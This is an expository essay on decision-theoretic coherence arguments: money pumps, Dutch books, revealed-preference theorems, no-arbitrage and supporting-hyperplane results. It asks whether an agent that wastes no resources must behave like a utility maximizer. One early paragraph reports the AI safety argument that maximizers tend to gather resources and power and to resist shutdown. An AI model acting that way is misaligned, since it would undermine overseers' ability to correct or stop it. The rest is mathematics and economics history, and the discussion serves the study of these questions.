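# Coherence Restated in Terms of Resources: Whether an Agent That Wastes Nothing Must Behave Like a Maximizer

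## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A coherence argument starts with a loss that an agent would want to avoid and concludes that any agent that avoids it must make consistent choices. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. In the resource version, the loss is waste, which means giving up money, energy or some other tradeable good and getting nothing for it. The strong form of the claim is that an agent that never wastes anything must behave like a maximizer, meaning that an observer could assign each possible result a number so that the agent always chooses the available result with the highest number. Economists and statisticians worked out most of the mathematics during the twentieth century, and AI safety writers took up the argument in 2007.

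In the usual example, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a pizza buyer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The buyer is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one cent to switch to pineapple. The buyer then accepts a free switch from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. The buyer now has the same slice as at the start and one cent less.

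The cent in this example is the resource, meaning a good, such as money or energy, that an agent can trade for other things and that is better to have more of, all else equal. The slice is the outcome, meaning whatever the agent ends up with apart from the resource. An agent is exploitable if it is liable to accept a series of trades that leaves it with the same outcome it started with but less of the resource. A course of action is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The buyer's course of action is dominated because the buyer could have kept both the mushroom slice and the cent. A choice is Pareto-efficient if no available option dominates it. When several goods are at stake, this means that no option gives more of one good without giving less of another.

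A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent's choices favor higher numbers. No utility function fits this buyer's topping preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. An exchange rate is the amount of one good the agent will give up for a unit of another, such as apples per orange.

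The example assumes that the buyer cares enough about toppings to pay for them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, makes this an explicit requirement: anybody who prefers X to Y should still prefer X after some small enough loss. Without it, an agent could escape the argument by never being willing to pay for anything. The example also assumes that a cent is worth having, though Yudkowsky points out that time would do as well. The minutes the buyer spends passing slices around are lost, and nobody else gains them. The argument does not determine which topping is best. Three toppings have six strict orderings, and a buyer with any of them would not have paid to go in a circle.

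AI safety writers wanted this result because it might let them predict how machines that nobody had built yet would behave. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether self-improving systems would behave predictably. If such systems shed their wasteful habits, and agents that waste nothing are maximizers, then people can predict something about these systems without knowing how they work inside. This matters for risk because, in the usual argument as Thornley (2023) lays it out in *There are no coherence theorems*, maximizers are likely to gather resources and power and to resist shutdown.

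### Three things "wastes nothing" can mean

In the weakest sense, an agent wastes nothing if it never accepts a series of trades that leaves it where it began but with less money. This condition is easy to meet, because an agent that refuses every trade meets it, whatever its preferences are.

An agent with circular preferences can sometimes satisfy it too, if the agent knows the offers in advance. Suppose the pizza buyer knows about all three. At the last one, the buyer would take mushroom over onion. Accepting the onion would therefore mean ending up with mushroom and a cent less, and the buyer would rather stop at pineapple. So the buyer makes one ordinary purchase, paying a cent for the pineapple, and turns down the onion.

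Philosophers call a series of offers that drains an agent in this way a money pump. Gustafsson argues that a proper money pump must work on an agent who knows the whole set-up beforehand, since losing to somebody with better information need not be irrational. He grants that foresight blocks the simple pump, so he rearranges the offers. In the pizza example, the buyer holds mushroom and can pay a cent to keep it and end the dealing. A buyer who declines is offered onion, and a buyer who declines that too is offered pineapple. The buyer reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take pineapple over mushroom. The choice at the second offer is therefore between onion and pineapple, and the buyer would take onion. This means the first choice is between onion and mushroom minus a cent. The buyer prefers the mushroom, so they pay a cent to keep a slice they could have kept for free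 by refusing all three offers.

A more demanding meaning is that the agent never passes up a free gain. In Yudkowsky's example, someone offers an agent 1.1 apples for 1 apple, and will hand them over whether a coin lands heads, lands tails, or does anything else. The agent assigns these three outcomes probabilities that sum to only 0.9, so it values the offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and refuses. Nobody has exploited the agent, since it still has its apple, but it has missed a risk-free gain of a tenth of an apple. The agent that refuses every trade avoids losing cycles, but it falls far short of this standard because it also refuses every trade that would give it a free gain.

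The most demanding meaning is that the agent never follows a dominated plan, where a plan covers all of its choices together. Suppose a workshop has two machines. In an hour, the first can make either 3 axles or 1 bolt, and the second can make either 1 axle or 3 bolts. The manager sets the first to make bolts and the second to make axles, and ends the hour with 1 axle and 1 bolt. The opposite settings would have produced 3 of each. The manager's choices don't form a cycle, and nobody else gains the missing parts. Neither setting passes up a free gain on its own, because giving up 3 axles for a bolt is reasonable for somebody who badly needs bolts. The waste shows only when both machines are considered together.

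An agent that avoids dominated plans also avoids the other two kinds of waste, provided the better alternative was available. The reverse doesn't hold, as the workshop shows, so proving only that an agent has no losing cycles isn't enough to prove that it is efficient.

### Three things that might follow

One possible conclusion is that the agent has consistent exchange rates. The workshop manager doesn't, because choosing 1 bolt over 3 axles makes sense only if a bolt is worth at least 3 axles, and choosing 1 axle over 3 bolts makes sense only if an axle is worth at least 3 bolts.

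In a comment on Thornley's essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a small theorem about how much an agent would pay to move from each outcome to each other one, where a negative amount means the agent wants money for moving. If the payments around a loop never add up to more than zero, the agent cannot have circular preferences. Suppose an agent will pay 2 cents to go from mushroom to pineapple and 3 cents to go from pineapple to onion. To avoid a loss, it has to demand at least 5 cents to go from onion back to mushroom.

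But a minimum of 5 cents still doesn't set an exact price. Suppose the agent demands 9 cents to trade its onion for mushroom. If somebody offered it 7 cents to make that trade and then sold the onion back for 5, the agent would gain 2 cents, but it would refuse the offer. The toppings get definite prices relative to one another only when the agent avoids both kinds of waste over every round trip available: 0 for mushroom, 2 for pineapple, and 5 for onion.

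A different conclusion is that the agent has some utility function over outcomes, which might only mean that it ranks them. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe these preferences as well as 100, 0 and −8 do, because only the order matters when outcomes are certain. A utility function also doesn't require a fixed exchange rate. A single function could describe an agent that gives three apples for its first orange and only one for its fifth.

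The strongest conclusion is that the agent maximizes expected utility. For each option, it multiplies the probability it assigns to each possible outcome by that outcome's utility and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. This makes the sizes of the utilities matter, as well as their order. Suppose the tea drinker can choose between coffee for sure and a coin flip between tea and milk. If the utilities are 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for milk, the flip is worth 2, the same as the coffee. If they are 100, 0 and −8, the flip is worth 46 and the coffee is worth 0. Both sets of utilities lead to the same choices among sure drinks, but only the second makes the agent prefer the flip to the coffee. So an argument that establishes only a ranking of outcomes doesn't establish that the agent maximizes expected utility.

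It hasn't established probabilities either. The standard arguments for those use Dutch books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that these are sets of bets that are each fair by the agent's own odds but together guarantee a loss. If an agent gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance, it will value "0.8 apples on heads, 0.8 apples on tails" at 1.04 apples, so it will trade a whole apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples however the coin lands. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but Thornley notes that it is no reason to have any particular kind of preferences.

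### What the resource adds

The best-known route to expected utility makes no mention of waste. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on game theory, considered an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four things about those preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
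- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of the two is worse than Y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

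Some textbooks list a fifth axiom, that only the final probabilities matter in a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. Preferences that satisfy these axioms rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. One can then measure utilities by offering the agent gambles. The worst prize is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a third prize and a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the best prize and otherwise the worst, the third prize has a utility of one fifth.

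Everything so far assumes an agent that already has preferences over every pair of lotteries, and that those preferences already follow the rules. A skeptic can fairly ask why a machine should be like that. The resource version tries to assume less by starting from what the agent will give up. The buyer pays a cent to switch from mushroom to pineapple, which is evidence that the buyer prefers pineapple. Economists call a preference inferred from choices in this way a revealed preference. The resource version then tries to derive the rules by showing that an agent that breaks one loses some of the resource. It still assumes that more of the resource is better, and Shah's table has an entry for every pair of outcomes, which excludes agents with incomplete preferences.

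How well the plan works depends a lot on the axiom. Transitivity is the easier case, as the pizza example shows, and independence is harder. Suppose somebody prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Many people have these preferences, which violate independence because the second pair is just the first pair preceded by a coin flip that wipes out the prize half the time. Yudkowsky turns this into a loss. Before the coin flip, the person pays a cent to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If the coin lands well, they face the first pair and pay another cent to switch back. But *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that the second payment is avoidable: somebody who settles on a plan before the flip and sticks to it never switches back, and so violates independence without completing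 a losing cycle. Gustafsson thinks that using plans to escape money pumps has problems of its own. Until that is settled, it remains unclear whether an agent that avoids losing cycles must maximize expected utility.

The same gap explains a disagreement over terms. A representation theorem starts from assumptions about preferences and derives a way of describing them, usually as expected utility maximization. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is one. Another is by the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities from the agent's preferences too, instead of taking them as given. A coherence theorem, loosely defined, shows that an agent that avoids some kind of loss can be described as consistent in some way. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem, as does Arbital's *Coherence theorems*. *Representation Theorems in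 Alignment* (2026) observes that on a loose enough definition, representation theorems are a subset of coherence theorems. John Wentworth, reviewing Yudkowsky's essay, finds it debatable whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's result belongs on the list of coherence theorems. Thornley's definition is the strictest. It requires a coherence theorem to show that any agent not representable as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and he argues that no such theorem exists. Shah's result about payments rules out only circular preferences, so it meets the loose definition but not Thornley's.

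An agent with a full expected utility representation can still make dominated choices, according to *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026). Suppose there are infinitely many possible states of the world, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every set of states counts as an event. Savage's axioms then force each single state to have probability zero. If we add to any option a bonus worth 1 unit of utility in state 1, half a unit in state 2, a third in state 3, and so on, the new option is better in every state. Yet the first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and after them the bonus is always below a thousandth, so the expected gain is below a thousandth. The same reasoning works for any finite number of states, so the expected gain is exactly zero. The agent has no circular preferences and is indifferent between the two options, though one dominates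 the other. The usual repair is to limit which sets of states count as events and require that probabilities add up across infinite collections of them, which makes the theory less general than Savage wanted.

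## Consistent prices from the absence of losing cycles, 1930s to 1970s

The short proof of Rohin Shah's theorem about payments around a loop shows where an agent's prices come from and why they may not be exact.

For any two outcomes x and y on a finite list, let w(x,y) be the most the agent will pay to move from x to y. If the agent demands 4 to make the move, w(x,y) is −4. A trader who knows these numbers can charge the full w for every move, and so profits from leading the agent around a cycle exactly when the w's along it add up to more than zero. Suppose no cycle has a positive sum.

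Pick any outcome as the start and give it the number u = 0. For every other outcome y, add up the w's along each path from the start to y, and let u(y) be the largest total. There is always a largest one, because going around a loop on the way never raises the total, and there are only finitely many paths without loops. Now take the best path to some outcome x and add the step from x to y. This is a path to y with a total of u(x) + w(x,y), and no path to y has a total above u(y). So, for every move,

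w(x,y) ≤ u(y) − u(x).

In other words, the agent never pays more for a move than the difference in u between its two ends. Conversely, if numbers with this property exist, the differences in u around any cycle add up to zero, so the w's add up to at most zero. An agent therefore has no losing cycles if and only if such numbers exist. If w equals the difference in u for every move, u is a potential function. This means that the value of getting from one outcome to another is the difference between their numbers, whatever the route.

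### The gap between buying and selling

Suppose an agent will pay up to 3 to move from A to B and up to 2 to move from B to C, and demands 4 to move from C back to A. A trader collects 5, pays out 4, and gains 1 every round. If the agent demands 6 instead, the trader loses 1 every round, and the method in the proof gives A, B and C the numbers 0, 3 and 5. Other numbers also fit, such as 0, 4 and 6. With A fixed at 0, B's number can be anything from 3 to 4, and C's can be anything from 2 above B's up to 6.

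Like the onion holder who turned down 7 cents, this agent can miss a free gain. It refuses 5.5 to move from C to A, although it could get back to C for 5. (The refusal is wasteful only if somebody really will sell the way back for 5. An agent that isn't sure the seller will still be there has a decent reason to hold out for more.)

The bid-ask gap is the difference between the most an agent will pay for a change and the least it will accept to reverse it. For a move from x to y, the gap is −w(y,x) − w(x,y). It can't be negative, or a trader could profit by moving the agent back and forth. If the gap is zero for every pair of outcomes, and there are still no losing cycles, the inequality w(x,y) ≤ u(y) − u(x) becomes an equality. This is because w(x,y) and w(y,x) then add up to zero, and so do their upper limits, u(y) − u(x) and u(x) − u(y), so neither can be below its limit. The values of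 u are then unique up to a constant, since any other values that fit must have the same differences.

An agent with no gaps accepts an offer whenever the money it gets plus the change in u is positive, so it maximizes u plus money. An agent that refuses every trade is the opposite extreme. If its w is minus a million for every move, the numbers 0, 3 and 5 fit its behavior, but so do 5, 3 and 0, and almost any others. An observer can therefore assign this agent a utility function without learning what it likes. An agent that avoids losses is a maximizer only if it also takes the free gains on offer.

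### The comparison with a force field

Carrying a 10-kilogram pack up a 100-meter hill takes about 9,800 joules of work against gravity, whether the path is steep or winding. Gravity returns the same amount on the way down. Physicists call a force conservative if the work it does between two places doesn't depend on the route, which lets them assign every place a potential energy. If some closed route returned more energy than it took, repeating it would supply unlimited energy, the physical version of a money pump.

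Friction also rules out free energy, but it doesn't produce a potential. Dragging a sled takes work in both directions, and a longer route takes more. A bid-ask gap acts like friction, because the trader who leads our agent around its loop when it demands 6 loses 1 each time. The comparison also suggests that a potential function need not imply preferences, since a boulder has a potential energy at every point on a hillside without preferring any of them.

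Smith and Foley (2008), in *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory*, worked out a condition under which the comparison with physics becomes exact. Each agent's utility must equal its money plus some function of its other goods, so another dollar always adds the same amount of utility. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. In an economy of such agents, Smith and Foley constructed exact counterparts of the potentials used in thermodynamics, including entropy. What an agent will pay for other goods then doesn't depend on the trades that led to its current holdings. With other preferences, an agent that has already spent a lot may pay less for the next good, so its past trades matter and the w's in the proof don't stay fixed.

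### Closed paths

Economists also encountered the cycle problem when they asked whether a consumer's willingness to swap goods always comes from a utility function. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, describes a consumer who gives each good a subjective value that depends on what they already hold. The ratio of two values is the consumer's exchange rate between those goods. A small trade looks worthwhile if, at the current rates, what the consumer gets is worth more than what they give up.

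In 1946 the French mathematician Jean Ville considered closed paths made up of such trades. Each step looks like an improvement, but the consumer ends up with what they had at the start. Ville's axiom rules these paths out. The argument reached English readers as Ville and Newman's *The Existence-Conditions of a Total Utility Function* (1951). Hosoya proves that if the consumer holds some of every good, and their subjective values don't change too abruptly as their holdings change, the axiom holds exactly when the exchange rates come from a utility function. If that function is smooth, the extra utility from a bit more of each good is proportional to the consumer's subjective values.

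But the factor of proportionality can differ from one set of holdings to another, so this result gives only a ranking. That fits Ville's weak assumption, which rules out only closed paths that go uphill the whole way. A conservative field meets a stronger condition, that the total work around every closed path is zero.

The loss in this theory can be in goods rather than money. Hosoya recounts a 1950 argument by Paul Samuelson about a consumer who is indifferent between bundles of goods x and y, between y and z, and between z and a bundle with the same proportions as x but less of each good. Starting with x, the consumer can make three trades they don't mind and end up with less of everything. Samuelson called such a consumer "easily cheated."

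With two goods, every consumer of the kind Hosoya describes satisfies the axiom. With three or more, the consumers who satisfy it form a nowhere dense set, so an arbitrarily small change in the exchange rates can break it. This is because the axiom is equivalent to the symmetry of a table of numbers that describes how the exchange rates respond to changes in holdings. For two goods, the table has one entry, so it is always symmetric. For three goods, it has two rows and two columns, and the two off-diagonal entries must be equal, although there is no obvious reason they would be.

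A consumer with no Ville cycles may still not be a maximizer. Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, showed that the absence of these cycles doesn't imply even the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids a consumer from buying x when y was affordable and later buying a different bundle y when x was affordable. In one of Hosoya's examples, a consumer values each of two goods in proportion to how much of it they already have. This fits the utility function ½(a² + b²), where a and b are the amounts, so there are no Ville cycles. With $2 to spend and both goods at $1, the consumer stops trading at one of each, because the rate at which they would exchange the goods then matches the prices. The utility there is 1, the lowest on the budget line. At 1.9 of one good and 0.1 of the other, it would be 1.81.

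### Finite purchase data

Economists usually have only a list of a consumer's purchases and the prices at the time, because nobody can observe a consumer along a continuous path. Samuelson had started working from such choices in 1938, and his weak axiom compares them two at a time. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the comparison to chains of any length. According to *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory* (Gardes and Garrouste, 2004), Ville had already independently given a general proof in one page, which the literature largely ignored.

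Houthakker's condition, the strong axiom, says that a chain of purchases may not return to its starting bundle if the consumer bought each bundle when they could have afforded the next, different one. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 uses a slightly weaker condition, which economists now call the generalized axiom. It allows for ties by letting a chain return to its start as long as no bundle in it was cheaper than the one the consumer bought instead.

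Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state Afriat's theorem exactly. The theorem covers finitely many purchases, made at positive prices by a consumer who can buy any non-negative quantity of each good. The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives each chosen bundle at least as much utility as anything else the consumer could have afforded. Concave means that the utility of the average of two bundles is never less than the average of their utilities. A matching result holds for the strong axiom, with a utility function that gives each budget a single best bundle.

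The requirement that utility increase is important because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles would otherwise fit any data. Likewise, the agent that never trades fits any numbers.

Suppose a shopper buys one candle when candles cost $1 each and two when they cost $2 each. These purchases satisfy the generalized axiom. At $2 each, the shopper spent $4 and could have bought just one candle, so they preferred two to one. At $1 each, they spent $1 and couldn't have bought two. A ranking that puts more candles above fewer explains both purchases.

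Yet a trader can make money from this shopper. The trader buys two candles on the cheap day and sells the shopper one. On the expensive day, the trader buys one more and sells the shopper two. The trader has spent $4, taken in $5, and has no candles left. The shopper could have saved that $1 by buying two candles on the cheap day and one on the expensive day.

Afriat's theorem accommodates the shopper by letting the value of a dollar change. For any two purchases, s and t, it requires numbers that satisfy

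u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices),

where λ(t) is positive and converts dollars at purchase t into utility. In the candle example, a dollar can be worth 2 units of utility on the cheap day and 1 on the expensive day, with the second candle adding 2 units. Perhaps the shopper was short of cash on the first day. That is an ordinary way to live, and it's enough to produce a profit for the trader. Houthakker's and Afriat's conditions, like Ville's, therefore yield a ranking and no fixed prices in money.

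### Prices in money

To get prices in money, every λ has to be 1. The mathematics for this came from R. T. Rockafellar's study of convex functions, whose graphs curve upward like a bowl. Such a function rises by at least as much as we would predict from its slope at the starting point. If we go around a loop of points and predict the rise at each step from the slope at the point we are leaving, the predictions add up to at most zero. Slopes with this property are called cyclically monotone. If w is the predicted rise, this is the condition that no cycle has a positive sum.

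Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, proved that the property is also sufficient. If an assignment of slopes is cyclically monotone, and no slope can be added without breaking cyclic monotonicity, then it consists of exactly the slopes of some convex function. These slopes determine the function up to an additive constant. The theorem also holds in many infinite-dimensional spaces.

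The counterpart for rankings came much later. *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* (2025) treats a regular case and compares it with Afriat's theorem. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) gives a general version, which uses the direction of each slope but not its size. A generalized form of Afriat's theorem follows as a corollary. The two families of results therefore differ in whether the data determine how steep the utility function is or only the direction in which it increases.

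The application to money comes from *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis* (Brown and Calsamiglia, 2007), which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for purchases to fit a utility function that is linear in money. Economists often measure a buyer's benefit as the difference between what the buyer would have paid and what they did pay, and this measure is valid under those conditions.

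Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, state the connection with money pumps directly. Suppose a trader may sell a consumer the bundles from any finite set of purchases in their original order, while buying them in a different order. The trader can't profit from any reordering if and only if there is a utility function U such that every bundle maximized U minus its cost. The candle shopper fails this test because the first purchase implies that the second candle was worth at most $1, while the second purchase implies that it was worth at least $2.

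In their own example, a consumer buys 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second when the prices are $1 and $2, then 2 of the first and 1 of the second when the prices are $2 and $1. Each bundle costs the consumer $5 but would have cost $4 on the other occasion. A trader who buys each bundle for $4 and sells it to the consumer for $5 makes $2 in total. Hosoya's consumer, who values each good in proportion to how much of it they have, would make exactly these purchases. A consumer can therefore satisfy Ville's axiom and still make purchases that a trader can exploit as a money pump.

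Lanier and colleagues also prove that the most a trader can extract equals the smallest amount of utility, in dollars, that the consumer could have wasted across all possible utility functions. Buying the same bundles in a better order saves money and leaves total utility unchanged, so under any utility function the consumer wasted at least the amount saved. Conversely, if the trader has chosen the best order, no profitable reordering of the trader's purchases is left, so some utility function fits them. By that function, the consumer wasted no more than the trader took.

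Like a bid-ask gap, a finite list of purchases leaves a range of possible values. Lanier and colleagues note that if we see only that a consumer bought one unit of a good at $1, the unit could be worth $1 to them or $1 million, because the purchase sets only a lower bound on its value.

### No-arbitrage as a standard of rationality

The statistician Bruno de Finetti had used the same kind of argument for probabilities in 1937. He supposed that for every event there is one price at which a person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A set of trades at these prices can guarantee the person a loss if and only if the prices violate the rules of probability. But using one price for both buying and selling assumes that there is no bid-ask gap.

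Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, propose that the core of economic rationality is the absence of arbitrage, meaning a riskless profit for somebody who trades with the agent. They consider the usual assumptions that preferences are complete and transitive unnecessary. Their theorem assumes that an agent who accepts a bet would also accept a smaller version of it, and would accept any two acceptable bets together. Under these assumptions, no combination of acceptable bets loses money in every possible case if and only if there is a probability distribution under which each bet has an expected value of at least zero.

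There may be many such distributions. If an agent will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and won't sell one for less than 40 cents, any probability of rain between 30% and 40% fits. The agent has a unique probability only if the two prices are equal, and Nau and McCardle don't think rationality requires that. They see people's inertia and dislike of small bets as strong evidence that the gap is real, and call it "internal friction."

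The economist Menahem Yaari objected that avoiding a sure loss would force people to be neutral about risk, which most people aren't. Nau and McCardle reply that his argument assumes an agent's preferences stay the same after each bet, which is reasonable only when the stakes are too small to affect anything else. A person can judge tiny bets by expected payoff alone and still buy house insurance.

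The probabilities in the theorem therefore combine how likely the agent thinks an event is with how much the agent would need the money if it happened. Suppose a farmer thinks a drought has a 20% chance, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to the farmer in a drought as otherwise. The two cases get weights of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the farmer will pay up to 0.4 / 1.2, or about 33 cents, for a small ticket that pays $1 in a drought. An observer who took that price as the farmer's belief would overestimate the belief by about 13 percentage points.

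Nau later developed the principle in a book, *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (2025), which treats the main representation theorems, including those for expected utility, as fairly small variations on it. Without the assumption of completeness, the theorems produce ranges or sets of values instead of the single values in the textbook versions. He also thinks it matters greatly whether money is involved. If two people bet money, an inconsistency makes one of them lose something that both can see. If the outcomes are private experiences, as they often are in expected utility theory, there may be no such loss. Nau's informal standard is "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked," but his formal condition covers only the second part, so the agent that refused 5.5 and gave up half a unit for nothing would satisfy it.

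Trade can close some of the gap between the prices at which individuals will buy and sell. If one person will buy a ticket at up to 30 cents and sell at 50, and another will buy at up to 40 and sell at 60, somebody dealing with both can sell a ticket for 40 and buy one for 50. Each person's gap is 20 cents, but the market's is only 10. Nau and McCardle conclude that a market's rationality is usually more complete than that of anybody in it, and that individuals come to look like maximizers by adapting to markets. "Bayesians are made, not born," they write. Consistent market prices are therefore weak evidence that any particular trader's prices are consistent.

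Nau and McCardle prove a similar result for whole economies with many goods. Suppose each agent that accepts some trades would also accept mixtures of them. Then a trader cannot extract money if and only if there are prices at which nobody can gain by selling something they own to buy more of something else. No agent's preferences need to be complete or transitive. Nau and McCardle point out that the absence of arbitrage here is Pareto efficiency, at least as far as the agents' declared trades reveal it, and that the prices come from the efficiency of the whole allocation.

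## From efficient choice to weights and probabilities, 1939 to 1955

A single efficient choice can also yield prices, without any trading or cycles. In the workshop, the first machine makes 3 axles or 1 bolt in an hour, and the second makes 1 axle or 3 bolts. Suppose each machine can now split its hour between the two parts or stand idle. If we plot axles across and bolts up, the possible outputs fill a four-sided area with corners at (0,0), (4,0), (3,3) and (0,4). This option set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

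The efficient outputs lie on the two outer edges, from (4,0) to (3,3) and from there to (0,4). The workshop produces one of them, (3.5, 1.5), when the first machine makes only axles and the second spends half its hour on axles and half on bolts. If each axle has a weight of 3 and each bolt a weight of 1, this output has a weighted sum of 12, and no possible output has more. Supporting weights are non-negative weights like these, under which a given option has the highest weighted sum. They amount to an exchange rate, here 3 bolts per axle. At the corner (3,3), any rate from a third of a bolt to 3 bolts per axle supports the choice, so an efficient choice can be consistent with a range of rates, much as a bid-ask gap is.

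Bitran and Magnanti (1977), in *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance*, give the general argument. With two goods, start from an efficient option and mark every point that would dominate it, possible or not. These points fill the quadrant above and to the right. The quadrant is convex, and it contains no possible option, because the starting option is efficient. If the option set is also convex, then by a theorem of geometry a straight line separates it from the quadrant. The line passes through the efficient option, since the two regions meet there, and it can't slope upward, or it would cut into the quadrant. We can therefore write it as ax + by = c, with neither a nor b negative, and no possible option has a weighted sum above c. With three goods the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, which gives the supporting hyperplane argument its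 name.

Conversely, if all the weights are positive, an option with the highest weighted sum must be efficient, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. This is true even if the option set isn't convex. Convexity is needed to show that every efficient option has the highest weighted sum under some weights, because an option set with a dent in it can have efficient options that don't have the highest sum under any weights.

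These weights come from one choice, and the agent need not use the same ones for the next. Each of the manager's original settings was efficient for its own machine, but no single pair of weights makes both settings the best choices for their machines. When the results of several choices are added together, a plan has the highest weighted sum only if each choice in it does, under the same weights. So an agent gets one exchange rate for all its choices only if the whole plan is efficient and the options are convex.

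### When a weight has to be zero

Suppose the possible amounts of two goods fill a quarter of a disc, with x² + y² ≤ 1 and neither amount negative. The point (0.6, 0.8) is efficient, and the weights 0.6 and 0.8 support it. The point (1, 0) is also efficient, because every other point has less of the first good, but only the weights 1 and 0, or positive multiples of them, support it. If we keep a weight of 1 on the first good and put 0.1 on the second, the point (0.995, 0.0995) has a weighted sum of about 1.005, which is more than the 1 at (1, 0). With any smaller positive weight on the second good, some point still has a higher sum than (1, 0), though it lies closer to (1, 0).

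An agent that stays at (1,0) turns down very good rates. It could give up 0.005 of the first good for about 20 times as much of the second, or 0.00005 for about 200 times as much. The rate grows without limit as the trades get smaller, so no finite exchange rate describes an agent that refuses them all.

Zero weights can also support options that aren't efficient. If the agent can have up to 1 unit of each of two goods, the option set is a square. The weights 1 and 0 give every point on its right-hand side the same highest sum, but only the top corner is efficient. So for a convex option set, any point that maximizes a weighted sum with all-positive weights is efficient, but some efficient points don't maximize any such sum. Every efficient point maximizes a sum with non-negative weights that aren't all zero, but so do some wasteful points.

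In 1953 Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell narrowed this gap. They proved that if an option set is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, every efficient point is a limit of points that are each best for some all-positive weights. On the disc, the best points for weights of 1 and 0.1, 1 and 0.01, and so on approach (1,0).

With three or more goods, however, such a limit can be inefficient. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a tilted cone adapted from the 1953 paper. A similar shape consists of all mixtures of points on the quarter circle from (1,0,0) to (0,1,0) and the extra point (0,1,1). The weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 support the point (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a weighted sum of 1, against 0.9 for the extra point. Every other point between the ends of the arc also has all-positive supporting weights, though the third weight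 must shrink as the points approach (0,1,0). The endpoint (0,1,0) is therefore a limit of such points, but (0,1,1) dominates it.

Che and colleagues characterized the efficient points by applying sets of weights in sequence. The first set keeps only the options with the highest weighted sum, the second keeps only the highest of those, and so on. They showed that if the option set is convex and includes its boundary, a point is efficient if and only if it survives some sequence in which no weight is negative and the last set of weights is all positive. The sequence never needs more rounds than there are goods. For (1,0) on the disc, the weights 1 and 0 eliminate every other point in the first round, and any positive weights will do in the second. The point (0,1,0) does not survive any such sequence. It passes the first round only if every good but the second has zero weight. Those weights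 also keep (0,1,1), which then eliminates (0,1,0) in the first round that gives the third good a positive weight.

The published version, *"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2024), adds a description that uses a single set of positive weights, some of which may be infinitely small compared with others. An infinitely small weight on the second good supports (1,0) on the disc, because every other point falls short on the first good by an ordinary amount. An agent with such weights uses the second good only to break ties. None of this is necessary if the option set has finitely many corners and flat sides, like the workshop's, because every efficient point then has ordinary, all-positive supporting weights.

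### Wald's theorem

In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald began to treat statistical methods as decisions that could lead to losses. He later applied the same geometry, with possible states of the world in place of goods.

Suppose a gardener has to decide each evening whether to cover some plants. Covering them costs $2, and a frost does $10 of damage if they are uncovered. The forecast is for cold on 80% of the evenings before a frost and on 20% of other evenings. The gardener has four simple rules to choose from:

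| Rule | Average loss if there is a frost | Average loss if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always cover | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cover if the forecast is cold | $3.60 | $0.40 |
| Never cover | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| Cover unless the forecast is cold | $8.40 | $1.60 |

Each rule is now a list of losses, one per state. The second rule dominates the fourth. The gardener can also choose between rules at random, so the option set contains all their mixtures and is convex. Smaller numbers are better here, but the hyperplane argument still applies, so every undominated rule has the lowest weighted loss under some weights. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, they have the form of a prior, the probabilities an agent gives the states before it sees any evidence.

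Following the forecast has the lowest expected loss for any prior chance of frost from about 6% to 50%. Tossing a fair coin each evening to decide between following the forecast and covering regardless is also an undominated rule, but it minimizes expected loss only when the prior is exactly 50%.

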